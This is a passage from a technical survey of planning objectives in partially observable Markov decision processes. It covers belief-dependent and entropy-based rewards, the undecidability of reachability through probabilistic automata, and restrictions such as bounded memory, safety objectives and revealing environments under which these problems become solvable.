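Araya-López and colleagues prove that if ρ is convex, the value function is convex too, so planners can adapt the usual piecewise-linear methods. If ρ is the maximum of *R* linear functions, each update produces *R* times as many lists of values as in an ordinary POMDP. If ρ is curved, as entropy is, the planner can replace it with tangents at a finite set of beliefs. If the tangents are off by at most ε, exact planning with them gives values within ε/(1 − γ) of the correct ones.

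A designer may also want to increase uncertainty, for example to protect privacy. Rewards for this are mostly concave, so the convexity result does not help. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (Molloy, 2026) covers both kinds of reward, provided that the reward changes at most in proportion to the change in belief. The value function then has the same property for every discount factor below 1, whereas earlier results for tasks with no final step required a discount factor below 0.5. A planner can use this property to bound the value of a belief from the values of nearby beliefs. The rule with a limit of 0.10 falls outside this theory as well, because it jumps at the limit.

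When the hidden fact is about the past, the designer must also choose which belief to score. *Active Perception with Initial-State Uncertainty* (2024) shows that a ρ-POMDP over the current state cannot generally express uncertainty about the system's initial state, so the designer again needs the joint belief.

### Paying for changes in belief

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that rewarding an agent whenever its belief changes can favor learning less. In one example, an agent is uncertain about four independent yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false. It can learn all four at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. The table gives the total reward without discounting.

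| Reward for each update | All four facts at once | Three facts, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in entropy | 4 | 3 |
| Rise in the sum of squared probabilities | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Sum of absolute changes in probability | 1.88 | 3 |

The first two totals depend only on the initial and final beliefs, because the intermediate terms cancel. The third counts every change in belief along the way, so the agent gets a higher total by learning in small steps. Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each a nonzero probability, a policy that gathers strictly more information has a higher total gain in any continuous, strictly convex score of the belief.

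This guarantee can fail when there are infinitely many possible worlds. In another of their examples, an alarm may ring after any delay or never, and the agent can inspect the machine at the start to learn whether it will ever ring. An agent that skips the inspection and waits eventually earns the same total reward for information, because its average uncertainty shrinks to zero. But at any finite time, it cannot tell an alarm that will ring later from one that never will.

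### Spreading visits over hidden states

Some objectives depend on how an agent distributes its time over the hidden states. The main example is state-entropy maximisation, which rewards an agent for dividing its time evenly among the states. It is often used to make an agent explore an environment before it has a task. If *d*(*s*) is the fraction of a run that the agent spends in state *s*, the agent's score is the entropy of *d*. An agent that spends equal time in each of four rooms scores 2 bits, and one that stays in a single room scores 0.

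*How to Explore with Belief* (Zamboni, Cirino et al., 2024) gives the example of a rescue robot that must cover unknown terrain to find an injured person but cannot see its own position. The designer wants high entropy over the robot's true positions. Without access to those positions, the designer could compute the entropy of the robot's observations or of positions drawn from its beliefs, but all three entropies can differ.

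A robot that stays in place and turns its camera can collect many different images. Its observation entropy is then high, but its position entropy is 0. A robot that walks through four identical-looking rooms has a position entropy of 2 bits and an observation entropy of 0.

In a companion paper, Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, ask when observation entropy is good enough. They prove that

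true entropy ≥ observation entropy − average entropy of the observation in a known state.

The last term measures sensor noise. If a robot stands still while a faulty sensor returns one of four readings at random, the observation entropy and the noise are both 2 bits, so the bound correctly falls to 0. When the sensor is reliable, the noise term is small, so high observation entropy guarantees high state entropy. In the paper's grid-world tests, maximising observation entropy worked almost as well as maximising true entropy when the noise was low, and much worse when it was high. When only some of the observations were noisy, penalising the unreliable ones recovered some of the lost performance.

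The companion paper also states that the true entropy can exceed the observation entropy by at most the logarithm of the observation matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. This limit does not hold in general. For the four identical rooms, the largest singular value is 2, which would limit the gap to 1 bit, but an agent that visits all four rooms equally has a gap of 2 bits.

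### Hallucination

Zamboni and colleagues' alternative to observation entropy is "believed" entropy. At each step, the designer draws a state from the agent's current belief, and the score is the entropy of the resulting path. The agent's actions affect its beliefs, so it can raise this score by making itself more uncertain, which Zamboni and colleagues call hallucination.

Suppose a robot starts in one of four rooms, with equal probability, and runs for four steps. The rooms form two connected pairs, so it can reach only one other room. Turning on a lamp would show it which room it is in. With the lamp on, it does best by spending two steps in each of its two rooms, which gives 1 bit of both true and believed entropy. With the lamp off, its belief stays equally divided among the four rooms, so its believed entropy, the average entropy of four independent draws from that belief, is 1.32 bits.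 The robot therefore scores higher with the lamp off, and it gets the same score whether it moves or sits still, even though sitting still gives a true entropy of 0.

The error comes from drawing each step's room separately, which ignores that a robot that has not moved is still in the same room. The robot's belief at each step is correct. If the designer drew whole paths from the robot's distribution over paths, every path would stay in one room for all four steps, and the score would be 0. With a correct model, the average entropy of these paths equals the average true entropy under every policy, for the same reason that a linear score agrees with the hidden fact.

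The exact objective here depends on the number of visits to each state. A joint belief over the current state and these counts would remove the hallucination, but it would rarely be practical, since an agent can divide 25 steps among 25 cells in about 63 trillion ways.

Hazan and colleagues proposed a different version of the objective in 2019, for observable states. It averages the time spent in each state over all runs, then takes the entropy of that average. Because the averaging comes first, correct beliefs give the same entropy as the true states, and there is no hallucination. But a robot that picks a room at random and stays there also scores the full 2 bits, since different runs cover different rooms. In a three-state example from Viteri and colleagues, every policy that maximises this entropy goes to a random state and stays there, although another action would have revealed an unknown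 fact about the environment.

Better observations never lower the maximum true entropy an agent can achieve. Savas, Hibbard and colleagues prove this in *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021) for the entropy of the entire sequence of states, which they maximise to make an agent hard for an outsider to predict. However, better observations can lower the maximum believed entropy. If the robot's lamp were always on, its best score would fall from 1.32 to 1.

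### Penalising uncertain beliefs

To counter hallucination, Zamboni and colleagues subtract a penalty for uncertainty at every step:

believed entropy − κ · Σ H(*b*ₜ),

where H(*b*ₜ) is the entropy of the belief at step *t* and κ is a weight that the designer chooses. In the dark, the robot's belief has an entropy of 2 bits at each of the four steps, so its score becomes 1.32 − 8κ. With the lamp on from the start, the penalty is 0 and the score stays at 1. The robot therefore prefers the lamp if κ is above about 0.04. If κ is too large, an agent may stay where it is sure of its position instead of exploring, so the designer has to tune it. A value of about 0.02 worked best in Zamboni and colleagues' experiments.

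They also bound the error of the believed entropy. Let H be the entropy of the true path, B the average entropy of the believed paths that accompany it, and *p* the probability that a believed path has more entropy than the true one. With *S* states, no path can have an entropy above log₂ *S*, so B is at most (1 − *p*) · H + *p* · log₂ *S*. Rearranging gives

H ≥ (B − *p* · log₂ *S*) / (1 − *p*).

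With 25 states and a believed entropy of 3 bits, the true entropy is at least 2.97 bits if *p* = 0.02, but is only guaranteed to be at least 1.36 bits if *p* = 0.5. The agent cannot tell which case applies because it never sees the true path. The penalty on uncertain beliefs is an indirect way to keep *p* low.

Zamboni and colleagues tested these objectives in grids of 25 and 36 cells, with 16 runs of each method. In some versions, the agent received a noisy reading of its position. In others, it saw only which of four rooms or which half of the grid it was in. They measured the entropy of the true states for every training objective.

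With reliable movement and little sensor noise, all the objectives worked equally well. As the observations became less informative, agents trained on observation entropy got worse, while those trained on believed entropy still did well. When moves failed 10% of the time, both did poorly, and adding the penalty helped. Across the tests, agents with the penalty learned faster or finished with higher true entropy than those trained on believed entropy alone. They also did better when the researchers added random errors to their beliefs.

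Training on the true states in a simulator usually gave the best results, even though the finished policy used only beliefs. The penalised objective did slightly better in a few extreme cases where the observations carried very little information about the states. The grids were small. The comparison covers only Zamboni and colleagues' methods, because no earlier algorithm addressed this problem.

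Much of the later work on state entropy still assumes that the agent observes its state. *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* (2025) spreads exploration over several agents in MDPs, and Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, finds policies with high state entropy without repeatedly simulating them. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) considers teams with partial observations, but describes maximising the entropy of each agent's observations or of the team's joint observations. Both of these can differ from the entropy of the hidden states.

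In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) describe an agent that treats its belief as part of its own state and tries to keep its future behaviour as varied as possible. Their general formula can reward both varied actions and unpredictable changes in what the agent sees and believes. A robot sitting in the dark would earn nothing for such changes, because its belief never changes. Their simulations rewarded only varied actions. The agent had to find food on a small grid without knowing which of two sources was full, and it died if it ran out of energy. It kept moving between the two sources, depending on its energy and beliefs, without any explicit reward for food or information.

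## Why the best achievable probability cannot be computed in general

Once the objective variable is part of the state, finishing a task means reaching a target state in a POMDP. The reachability value is the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching the target. In an MDP, an algorithm can compute this value in time polynomial in the size of the model. In a POMDP, the agent can still update its joint belief easily, but no algorithm can compute or even approximate the reachability value for every POMDP.

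### Questions that no algorithm can answer

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every possible input. The classic example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. No checker can answer this correctly for every program. Given any checker that always gives an answer, a programmer could write a program that applies the checker to its own code, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about that program. Running a program and waiting can show that it stops, but no amount of waiting proves that it will never stop.

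Researchers usually prove that a question is undecidable by reducing the halting problem to it. They show how to translate any program into an input for the question, so that the answer determines whether the program stops. An algorithm for the question would then solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

### Automata that flip coins

The reduction for POMDPs goes through the probabilistic finite automaton, a model that Michael Rabin introduced in 1963. It has a finite set of states and reads a word one letter at a time. Each letter has a matrix M of probabilities for moving from any state to any other. If π is the starting distribution and *f* is a list with a 1 for every accepting state and a 0 for every other state, the probability of accepting a word of *m* letters is

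π · M₁ · M₂ · … · Mₘ · *f*.

The emptiness problem is to decide whether any word has an acceptance probability above a given threshold λ. For example, the parcel robot's unreliable gripper can be modelled with the states "no parcel" and "parcel" (accepting) and the single letter "collect". Words of one, two and three letters have acceptance probabilities of 0.8, 0.96 and 0.992, so for λ = 0.99 the answer is yes. In general, the problem is undecidable for every fixed λ strictly between 0 and 1. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) surveys the known proofs.

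Any such automaton can be turned into a POMDP in four steps.

1. The automaton's states become hidden states, and its starting distribution becomes the initial belief.
2. Its letters become actions with the same transition probabilities.
3. Every state produces the same observation, so the agent learns nothing as it acts.
4. A new action, "stop", leads to the target from an accepting state and to a dead end from any other state.

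The agent has nothing to react to, so its plan is a fixed list of actions. Fijalkow (2017), in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata*, notes that a strategy for such a "blind" POMDP is a word. If the agent takes the actions in a word and then stops, its probability of reaching the target is the word's acceptance probability. Choosing a word at random gives an average of these probabilities, which is never higher than the best of them. The reachability value is therefore above λ exactly when some word has an acceptance probability above λ. An algorithm that could compare the value with λ for every POMDP, including blind ones, would solve the emptiness problem.

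### Why approximation fails too

Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda first proved in 1969 that the emptiness problem is undecidable. In their construction, and in later ones based on it, the acceptance probability of a successful word only slightly exceeds the threshold. Anne Condon and Richard Lipton's 1989 work implies that even a rough answer cannot be computed in general. No algorithm can always tell whether an automaton accepts some word with probability above 2/3 or accepts every word with probability below 1/3, even when one of the two is guaranteed to be true.

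The proof starts from two-counter machines. Each machine has a finite set of internal states and two counters that hold whole numbers. At each step it checks which counters are zero, changes each by at most 1 and moves to another internal state. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that these machines can compute anything a computer can, so their halting problem is undecidable.

In Rote's version of the proof, the automaton reads a word that should be a complete record of a run that stops. For each step, the record gives the two counters as rows of symbols, one symbol per unit, followed by the internal state. The automaton can easily check that the record starts and ends correctly and follows the machine's rules for changing state. It cannot directly check that a counter's value agrees with its value one step earlier, because the counters may exceed any number that a finite memory can hold. Instead,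 it compares the lengths of two rows by flipping coins:

- For "different", it flips a red coin twice for each symbol in the first row and an orange coin twice for each symbol in the second.
- For "same", it flips a blue coin and a green coin once each for every symbol in either row.

A side wins if at least one of its coins comes up heads every time and neither of the other side's coins does. In almost every test, neither side wins. If the rows are equally long, the automaton flips all four coins the same number of times, so the two sides have equal chances. If the rows have 10 and 22 symbols, it flips the red coin 20 times but the blue and green coins 32 times each. The chance of all heads is 2⁻²⁰ for red and 2⁻³² each for blue and green, so "different" is at least 2,048 times as likely to win as "same". The advantage would be smaller if the lengths were closer, so the automaton also tracks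 their difference modulo 12 and declares the rows different if the remainder is not 0.

The automaton runs one such test for each pair of counter values that should agree, adjusting where a counter should have changed by 1. It classifies the record as correct if every test returns "same" and incorrect if every test returns "different", and otherwise gives no verdict. The two verdicts are equally likely for a true record, but "incorrect" is at least 2,048 times as likely as "correct" for a false one.

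Verdicts are rare, so the word repeats the record many times. The automaton accepts at the first "correct" verdict. It rejects if ten "incorrect" verdicts come first, or if the word ends without a decision. If the machine stops, a word that repeats the true record often enough is accepted with probability above 0.99, because the chance of ten "incorrect" verdicts in a row is only 1 in 1,024. If the machine never stops, every record is false, and no word is accepted with probability above 0.01. Telling these two cases apart would solve the halting problem.

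Rote shows how to make the two probabilities as close to 1 and 0 as desired, so no algorithm can guarantee an error below 0.5 for every POMDP. An algorithm that always answers 0.5 already has an error of at most 0.5.

The same construction can encode a mathematical question as a planning problem. For example, a machine can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. The POMDP constructed from this machine has a value above 0.99 if Goldbach's conjecture is false and at most 0.01 if it is true.

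A planner can always calculate lower bounds by finding the best plan of at most 1 step, then 2, then 3. These bounds rise towards the reachability value, but the planner cannot know in general how close they are. Rote estimates that a machine that stops after *m* steps requires about 5 · 4^(*m*²) repetitions of its record, which is over five quadrillion for *m* = 5. No computable formula can give a length that is always enough for a nearly optimal plan, because a planner could then search all plans up to that length and approximate the value after all.

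Madani, Hanks and Condon applied this theory to planning in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003). They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP without a fixed final step, whether a good enough policy exists. This holds for total reward (discounted or not), average reward and avoiding bad states. The result answered a question that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis raised in 1987. For undiscounted objectives such as reaching a target, no algorithm can approximate the best achievable value in every POMDP either. But Fijalkow and colleagues report that an algorithm can approximate the highest probability of avoiding bad states forever in any POMDP.

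### One fixed model

The difficulty arises even in small models whose transition probabilities are all known. In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, Rote (2024) constructs an automaton with seven states and six letters for which the emptiness problem is undecidable at a threshold of 1/7 when only the starting distribution varies. In the corresponding POMDP, the starting distribution is the agent's initial belief, so no algorithm works for every initial belief, even one designed specifically for that model.

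The successful words in this construction are accepted with probability barely above 1/7, so the result does not rule out approximation for that model. In 2010, Gimbert and Oualhadj found a way to widen such margins, and Fijalkow later simplified it. Suppose the original automaton accepts a word with probability *p*. A new automaton works in rounds and starts each one by flipping a fair coin. After heads, it accepts for good if the original accepts *n* copies of the word in a row. After tails, it rejects for good if the original rejects *n* copies in a row. If neither happens, it starts another round. With *p* = 0.51 and *n* = 100, acceptance is (0.51/0.49)¹⁰⁰, or about 55, times as likely as rejection. Given enough rounds, the new automaton accepts with probability above 0.98. If no word has *p* above 0.5, the new automaton never accepts with probability above 0.5.

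With this method, Rote obtains an arbitrarily wide gap using 15 states and six letters, but the transition probabilities are no longer fixed. Volker Claus showed in 1981 that the emptiness problem is decidable when there are only two states.

### Hidden progress and limited budgets

Whether an agent can finish a task with probability above *p* is undecidable, even if task progress is almost the only thing the agent cannot see. In the unfolding, finishing the task means reaching a pair whose second member is a finished stage.

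Rote's survey shows that the emptiness problem remains undecidable for automata with two letters and one starting state, in which each letter leads either to a definite next state or to one of two states with probability 0.5 each. A designer can use such an automaton as a reward machine. At each step, the environment flips a fair coin that the agent cannot see, and the machine moves according to the agent's action and the coin. Nothing else in the environment changes. The agent knows the machine's rules and its own actions but not the coin flips, so it does not know its progress. Deciding whether the agent can finish with probability above *p* is the same as solving the emptiness problem.

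Problems with cost limits are undecidable for a simpler reason. If every action costs zero, the budget never runs out, so "reach the target within budget" is the same problem as "reach the target". A planner that solved every cost-limited problem would therefore also solve this one, which is undecidable. Problems like the hallway robot's, in which every action has a positive cost and the total has an upper limit, are still solvable.

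Negative costs create a different problem, because they let the agent offset the costs it has already incurred. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) studies agents that must reach a target with probability 1 at the lowest expected total cost. It builds a repeatable task from an automaton. The agent feeds the automaton a word and then declares that it has finished, which has a cost of −1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and 1 if it is not. The agent then returns to the start, where it can either repeat the task or leave for the target.

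If some word has an acceptance probability of 0.6, each bet has an expected cost of −0.2, so the agent can make its expected total cost as low as it likes by betting more often before it leaves. If no word has an acceptance probability above 0.5, betting never helps. Therefore, no algorithm can approximate the lowest expected cost for every such problem. If every cost is positive, an algorithm can approximate it, though in the worst case its running time is doubly exponential in the size of the model.

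### What discounting changes

Discounting makes distant rewards negligible, so a planner can ignore everything after a certain number of steps. If each reward is between 0 and 1, all rewards after the first *n* steps add up to at most γ^*n*/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 this is 100 · 0.99^*n*, which falls below 0.01 at *n* = 917. The best value achievable in 917 steps is therefore within 0.01 of the best value achievable with no step limit. Computing it may still take too long. Fijalkow and colleagues note that deciding whether a policy can achieve a given total in a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

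Madani and colleagues' result for discounted rewards concerns comparing the best value exactly with a threshold. If the best value is 7.3 and the threshold is 7.2, an approximation to within 0.04 is enough to show which is larger. If the two are equal, no approximation, however precise, can rule out a small difference between them. A planner that keeps improving its approximation will therefore reach an answer in every case except an exact tie, but no algorithm can recognise all the ties. This limit matters little to designers who can tolerate a small error.

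They may lose more by choosing a discounted objective. Suppose one plan reaches the target immediately with probability 0.6 and another reaches it after 50 steps with probability 0.9. With a reward of 1 for reaching the target and γ = 0.99, the first plan has a value of 0.6 and the second has a value of 0.9 · 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.545, so the agent chooses the first even though it is more likely to fail. A discount factor closer to 1 would reverse this choice, but the planner would then have to look further ahead.

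### Tasks that never end

Some tasks have no final step. A Büchi objective requires the run to visit certain states infinitely often, as when a patrol robot must keep returning to a checkpoint. A coBüchi objective requires the run to avoid certain states from some point on, as when a controller may make mistakes at first but must eventually stop. A parity objective, which can express both, gives every state a number and requires the lowest number that occurs infinitely often to be even. For example, if checkpoints have number 0 and all other states have number 1, the run must visit checkpoints infinitely often.

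In *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013) worked out which questions about these objectives an algorithm can answer. In the table, "yes" means an algorithm exists, though it may need exponential time, and "no" means the question is undecidable. A threshold is any fixed probability strictly between 0 and 1.

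| Objective | Probability 1, unlimited memory | Probability 1, finite memory | Positive probability, unlimited memory | Positive probability, finite memory | Threshold, either kind of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| coBüchi | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Parity | no | yes | no | yes | no |

The last column follows from the undecidability of the emptiness problem. An agent needs only finite memory to output a word, so restricting it to finite memory does not make the best achievable probability computable.

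Memory matters in the other columns because an agent with unlimited memory can keep reducing its risks. Suppose the parcel robot must make deliveries forever, and arriving at the door without a parcel ends its work. If it always makes *k* attempts to collect a parcel, each delivery fails with probability 0.2^*k*, so sooner or later one will fail. If it makes one attempt before the first delivery, two before the second and so on, its probability of never failing is 0.8 · 0.96 · 0.992 · …, or about 0.76. This plan requires the robot to count its deliveries without limit, and with any finite memory its probability of never failing is 0.

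An agent with finite memory and its environment together form a system with finitely many combined states. With probability 1, the run eventually enters a group of combined states that it never leaves, and it visits every state in that group infinitely often. To find out whether the objective holds with probability 1, a planner only has to check these groups. Which groups exist depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. Chatterjee and colleagues also prove that if some finite amount of memory is enough for a parity objective, then 2^(3*dN*) memory states are enough, where *N* is the number of environment states and *d* is how many different numbers the objective uses. This limit makes the search finite, but it can be very large. With ten environment states and two numbers, it is 2⁶⁰.

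Whether an agent can reach a target with probability exactly 1 is also decidable. For a blind agent, the planner only needs to track the belief support, the set of states with non-zero probability. A word succeeds with probability 1 if every state in the final support is accepting. An automaton with seven states has at most 127 supports, so the planner can search them all. For the endless objectives, the support is not always enough. Chatterjee and colleagues give a coBüchi example in which an agent with finite memory can succeed with probability 1, but only if it remembers more than the support.

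Success is limit-sure if the agent can make its probability as close to 1 as desired, even if it cannot reach 1. The parcel robot can make its chance of holding a parcel as high as it likes by trying again, but no number of attempts makes it certain, so its success is limit-sure but not almost-sure. Gimbert and Oualhadj proved that no algorithm can decide for every probabilistic automaton whether success is limit-sure.

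Some objectives remain undecidable even when the agent must achieve them with probability 1. Chatterjee and Chmelík (2014), in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, study the long-run average of rewards between 0 and 1. An algorithm can decide whether an agent with finite memory can achieve an average of 1 with probability 1. Whether the agent can achieve an average above 0.9 with probability 1 is undecidable, even if its memory is finite.

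### Solving particular problems

Undecidability means that no single algorithm works for every POMDP, but a particular POMDP may still be solvable. For example, a short calculation gave the hallway robot's best chance of success, 0.860. Some whole classes of POMDP are solvable too. For expected cost with positive costs, Chatterjee and colleagues found that their method worked well on many standard examples, despite its worst-case running time.

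For reachability, Storm and a similar program, PRISM, calculate lower and upper bounds like those for the hallway robot. Both bounds are correct whenever the program stops. If a designer needs a success probability of at least 0.8 and the lower bound is 0.85, the requirement can be met. If the bounds are 0.3 and 0.9, more computing time may bring them closer together, but Fijalkow and colleagues note that this is not guaranteed in general.

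## Restrictions under which hidden-state objectives become solvable

The undecidable planning problems have no limit on the length of a run or on the policy's memory, and the agent may never learn how its actions turned out. A designer can limit the run length or the memory, or require the environment to give the agent certain information. An environment that meets such an information requirement may stop meeting it once the designer adds a hidden objective variable to the state.

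### Limits on steps and costs

With a finite horizon, every run ends after a fixed number of steps *n*. An agent with two actions and three observations can have at most 6^*n* histories, or about 60 million for *n* = 10. A planner can examine them one at a time and reuse its memory, so the problem is in PSPACE. A hidden total does not change this, because it can take only finitely many values in *n* steps.

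A cap on total cost has the same effect if every action has a positive cost, as in the hallway robot's problem. The number of steps can still be very large compared with the length of the problem's description. For example, a cap of 1,000,000 takes seven digits to write but allows a million steps at 1 unit each.

Positive costs help even without a cap if the agent must reach its target with probability 1 at the lowest expected cost. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that when this cost is finite, it is at most doubly exponential in the size of the model. This limits how far ahead a planner has to look, though the distance may still be very large because some models come close to the bound.

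### A fixed amount of memory

For any POMDP and any margin of error, some policy with finite memory comes within that margin of the reachability value. Fijalkow and colleagues show this by constructing a policy that follows a nearly optimal one for enough steps and then acts arbitrarily. But no algorithm can compute in general how much memory is enough. The problem becomes decidable if the designer fixes the number of memory states.

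A policy with a fixed number of memory states is a finite list of probabilities, one for each action in each combination of memory state and observation. The policy and the environment together form a finite Markov chain, and the chain's probability of reaching the target is a ratio of polynomials in those probabilities. This probability can exceed a given threshold exactly when a corresponding system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, and an algorithm can decide whether it does.

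Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, study whether such a policy can bring the probability as close to 1 as desired. NP-complete means that an algorithm can check a proposed solution quickly, but that finding one is as hard as any problem with this property. Their main example works like the parcel robot's gripper. Suppose the robot starts at the depot and has no memory. At each step it leaves for the door with probability ε and otherwise tries to collect the parcel, which works 80% of the time. It arrives with the parcel with probability

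0.8(1 − ε) / (0.8 + 0.2ε),

which is 0.878 for ε = 0.1 and 0.988 for ε = 0.01. At ε = 0, the robot never leaves and its chance of success falls to 0. The limit of these increasingly good policies is therefore useless, so the planner cannot search for a single best policy.

Asadi and colleagues search for ranks instead. An action of rank *k* gets a probability proportional to ε^*k*, so here collecting has rank 0 and leaving has rank 1. There are finitely many ways to assign ranks, and an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether a given assignment succeeds as ε shrinks. If none succeeds, then no policy with the chosen amount of memory does, but a policy with more memory might.

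### Staying safe is easier than finishing

A safety objective requires the run to avoid bad states forever. An algorithm can approximate the highest probability of avoiding them in any POMDP, but no algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching a target in every POMDP.

Suppose a pump that nobody can turn off is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound pump never fails, and a faulty one fails with probability 0.5 at each step. The probability that the pump survives *n* steps is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.5^*n*, which is 0.75 after one step, 0.625 after two and about 0.5005 after ten. Each of these is an upper bound on the probability that it survives forever, because a failed run stays failed. The planner can get a lower bound of 0.5 by counting only the case where the pump is sound, and the upper bounds converge to this value as *n* grows.

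*An algorithmic approximation of the infimum reachability probability for Probabilistic Finite Automata* (Giro, 2010) proves that upper and lower bounds on the highest probability of safety always converge when the agent receives no observations. Giro's algorithm computes the lowest probability of ever reaching a set of states, which is 1 minus the highest probability of avoiding it. The upper bounds on safety come from trying every sequence of *r* actions. The lower bounds come from plans that follow a finite list of actions and then repeat a loop forever. Each such plan produces a finite Markov chain, so the planner can compute the plan's probability of safety exactly.

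Plans that end in a loop are enough because a nearly optimal plan takes almost all its risk in its early steps. After that, the planner can ignore a few unlikely states and keep the rest safe with certainty. Certainty depends only on which transitions are possible, so the planner needs to track only sets of states. With *N* states there are at most 2^*N* sets, so the loop never needs more than 2^*N* actions. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a robot makes three moves to the right, each of which works with probability 0.9, and then moves up and down between two safe cells forever. It reaches those cells as planned with probability 0.729.

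When the objective is to reach a target, only the lower bounds always converge. A run that has not reached the target after *n* steps may still reach it later, and no general method gives upper bounds that converge to the true value.

This difference carries over to hidden objective variables. If harm comes in whole units and the limit is *B*, the designer can record the total as 0, 1, …, *B* or "over the limit". The unfolding is then finite, and "never exceed the harm limit" means never reaching "over the limit". A planner can approximate the best probability of achieving this even if the agent never observes the harm. "Eventually finish the task" means reaching a target, so in general no algorithm can approximate the best probability of achieving it.

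An agent that only has to stay within its limit may do best by doing nothing. If it must also finish a task, the problem is again one of reaching a target. It is just as hard as reaching a target with no limit, because it includes every task that causes no harm.

Comparing safety with an exact threshold is also undecidable. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if any policy exceeds a given safety threshold, one with finite memory does too. A planner that tries larger and larger controllers will therefore find such a policy if one exists, but may search forever otherwise.

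### Environments that reveal their state

A planner can simplify a POMDP by tracking only the belief support, which is the set of environment states that the agent considers possible. These sets are the states of a belief-support MDP, where each action leads from one set to another, depending on the observation. There are finitely many such sets, so a planner can solve this MDP completely.

The simplification discards all probabilities, which can make its answer wrong. Suppose a machine breaks permanently with probability 0.1 at each step, without any signal, and the objective is for it to be working infinitely often. From the first step on, the support is {working, broken}. A planner that counts a support as good whenever it contains a good state will report that the objective holds. But the probability that the machine is still working after 50 steps is only about 0.005, and it eventually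 breaks with probability 1.

In *Revelations*, Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by requiring that the agent repeatedly learn the exact current state. They define two versions of this requirement.

- A POMDP is weakly revealing if, under every policy, the agent can work out the current state infinitely often with probability 1. One example is a system that keeps resetting and gives a visible signal each time.
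- A POMDP is strongly revealing if every possible transition has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state.

In the strongly revealing version of the tiger problem, the agent occasionally learns for certain where the tiger is by listening. An algorithm can check the strong condition in polynomial time by examining each transition. Checking the weak condition is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time.

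Each revelation reduces the belief to a single state, so uncertainty cannot grow without limit. Belly and colleagues define a parity objective as requiring the highest number that occurs infinitely often to be even. In a strongly revealing POMDP, an agent can achieve such an objective with probability 1 exactly when it can do so in the belief-support MDP, provided that the planner labels each support with the highest number among its states. Deciding whether the agent can do this is EXPTIME-complete.

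In weakly revealing POMDPs, the method works if the objective uses only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, which covers Büchi and coBüchi objectives. With 1, 2 and 3, the problem is undecidable. Belly and colleagues give an example of repeated rounds separated by a visible reset. In each round, the agent can wait for evidence before it acts, and it must succeed infinitely often but fail only finitely often. It can do this by waiting longer in every round, as the parcel robot made more attempts before each delivery, and again no finite memory is enough. The agent grows more confident with each longer wait, but the supports do not show this.

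Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing POMDPs*, extend the results for strongly revealing POMDPs from success with probability 1 to success with any probability. They prove that an exponential-time algorithm can approximate the best probability of achieving any parity objective, including reaching a target, and that an agent that can bring its probability of success arbitrarily close to 1 can also achieve exactly 1. For example, suppose the parcel robot has a sensor that reports whether the gripper holds the parcel, but only 10% of the time. The robot can keep trying until the sensor confirms that it has the parcel, which eventually happens with probability 1.

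| Can the agent reach the target … | Any POMDP, any policy | Any POMDP, fixed small memory | Strongly revealing POMDP, any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete | NP-complete | in EXPTIME |
| with probability as close to 1 as desired? | undecidable | NP-complete | in EXPTIME |
| with probability above a threshold? | undecidable | decidable | approximation in EXPTIME |

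The method is also useful for POMDPs that do not reveal their state. A planner can add a small chance of revealing the state to every transition, which can only help the agent. If the agent cannot achieve its objective with probability 1 in the modified model, it cannot do so in the original either. However, being able to do so in the modified model does not imply that it can in the original.

Some objectives have no target and depend on the average reward per step over an endless run. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, September 2026) proves that approximating the best long-run average reward in strongly revealing POMDPs is EXPTIME-complete. The main application is a system whose sensors sometimes report nothing but are never wrong.

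Their algorithm first finds groups of supports in which the agent can stay forever. Within such a group, the best average does not depend on the initial belief, because an agent that starts from a less favourable belief can wait until it learns its state and then steer to wherever it would rather have started. The delay does not affect an infinite average. The algorithm then replaces staying in a group with a "commit" action that reaches a target with probability equal to the group's best average, so an average of 0.7 becomes a probability of 0.7. This turns maximising the average into a reachability problem, which the 2025 algorithm can approximate.

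The problem is EXPTIME-hard because it is at least as hard as deciding whether an agent can stay safe with probability 1 in an ordinary POMDP, which is itself EXPTIME-hard. Limits on harm are easier to handle than task completion because an approximation algorithm exists for them, but that algorithm may be slow.

### Environments where observations settle the next state

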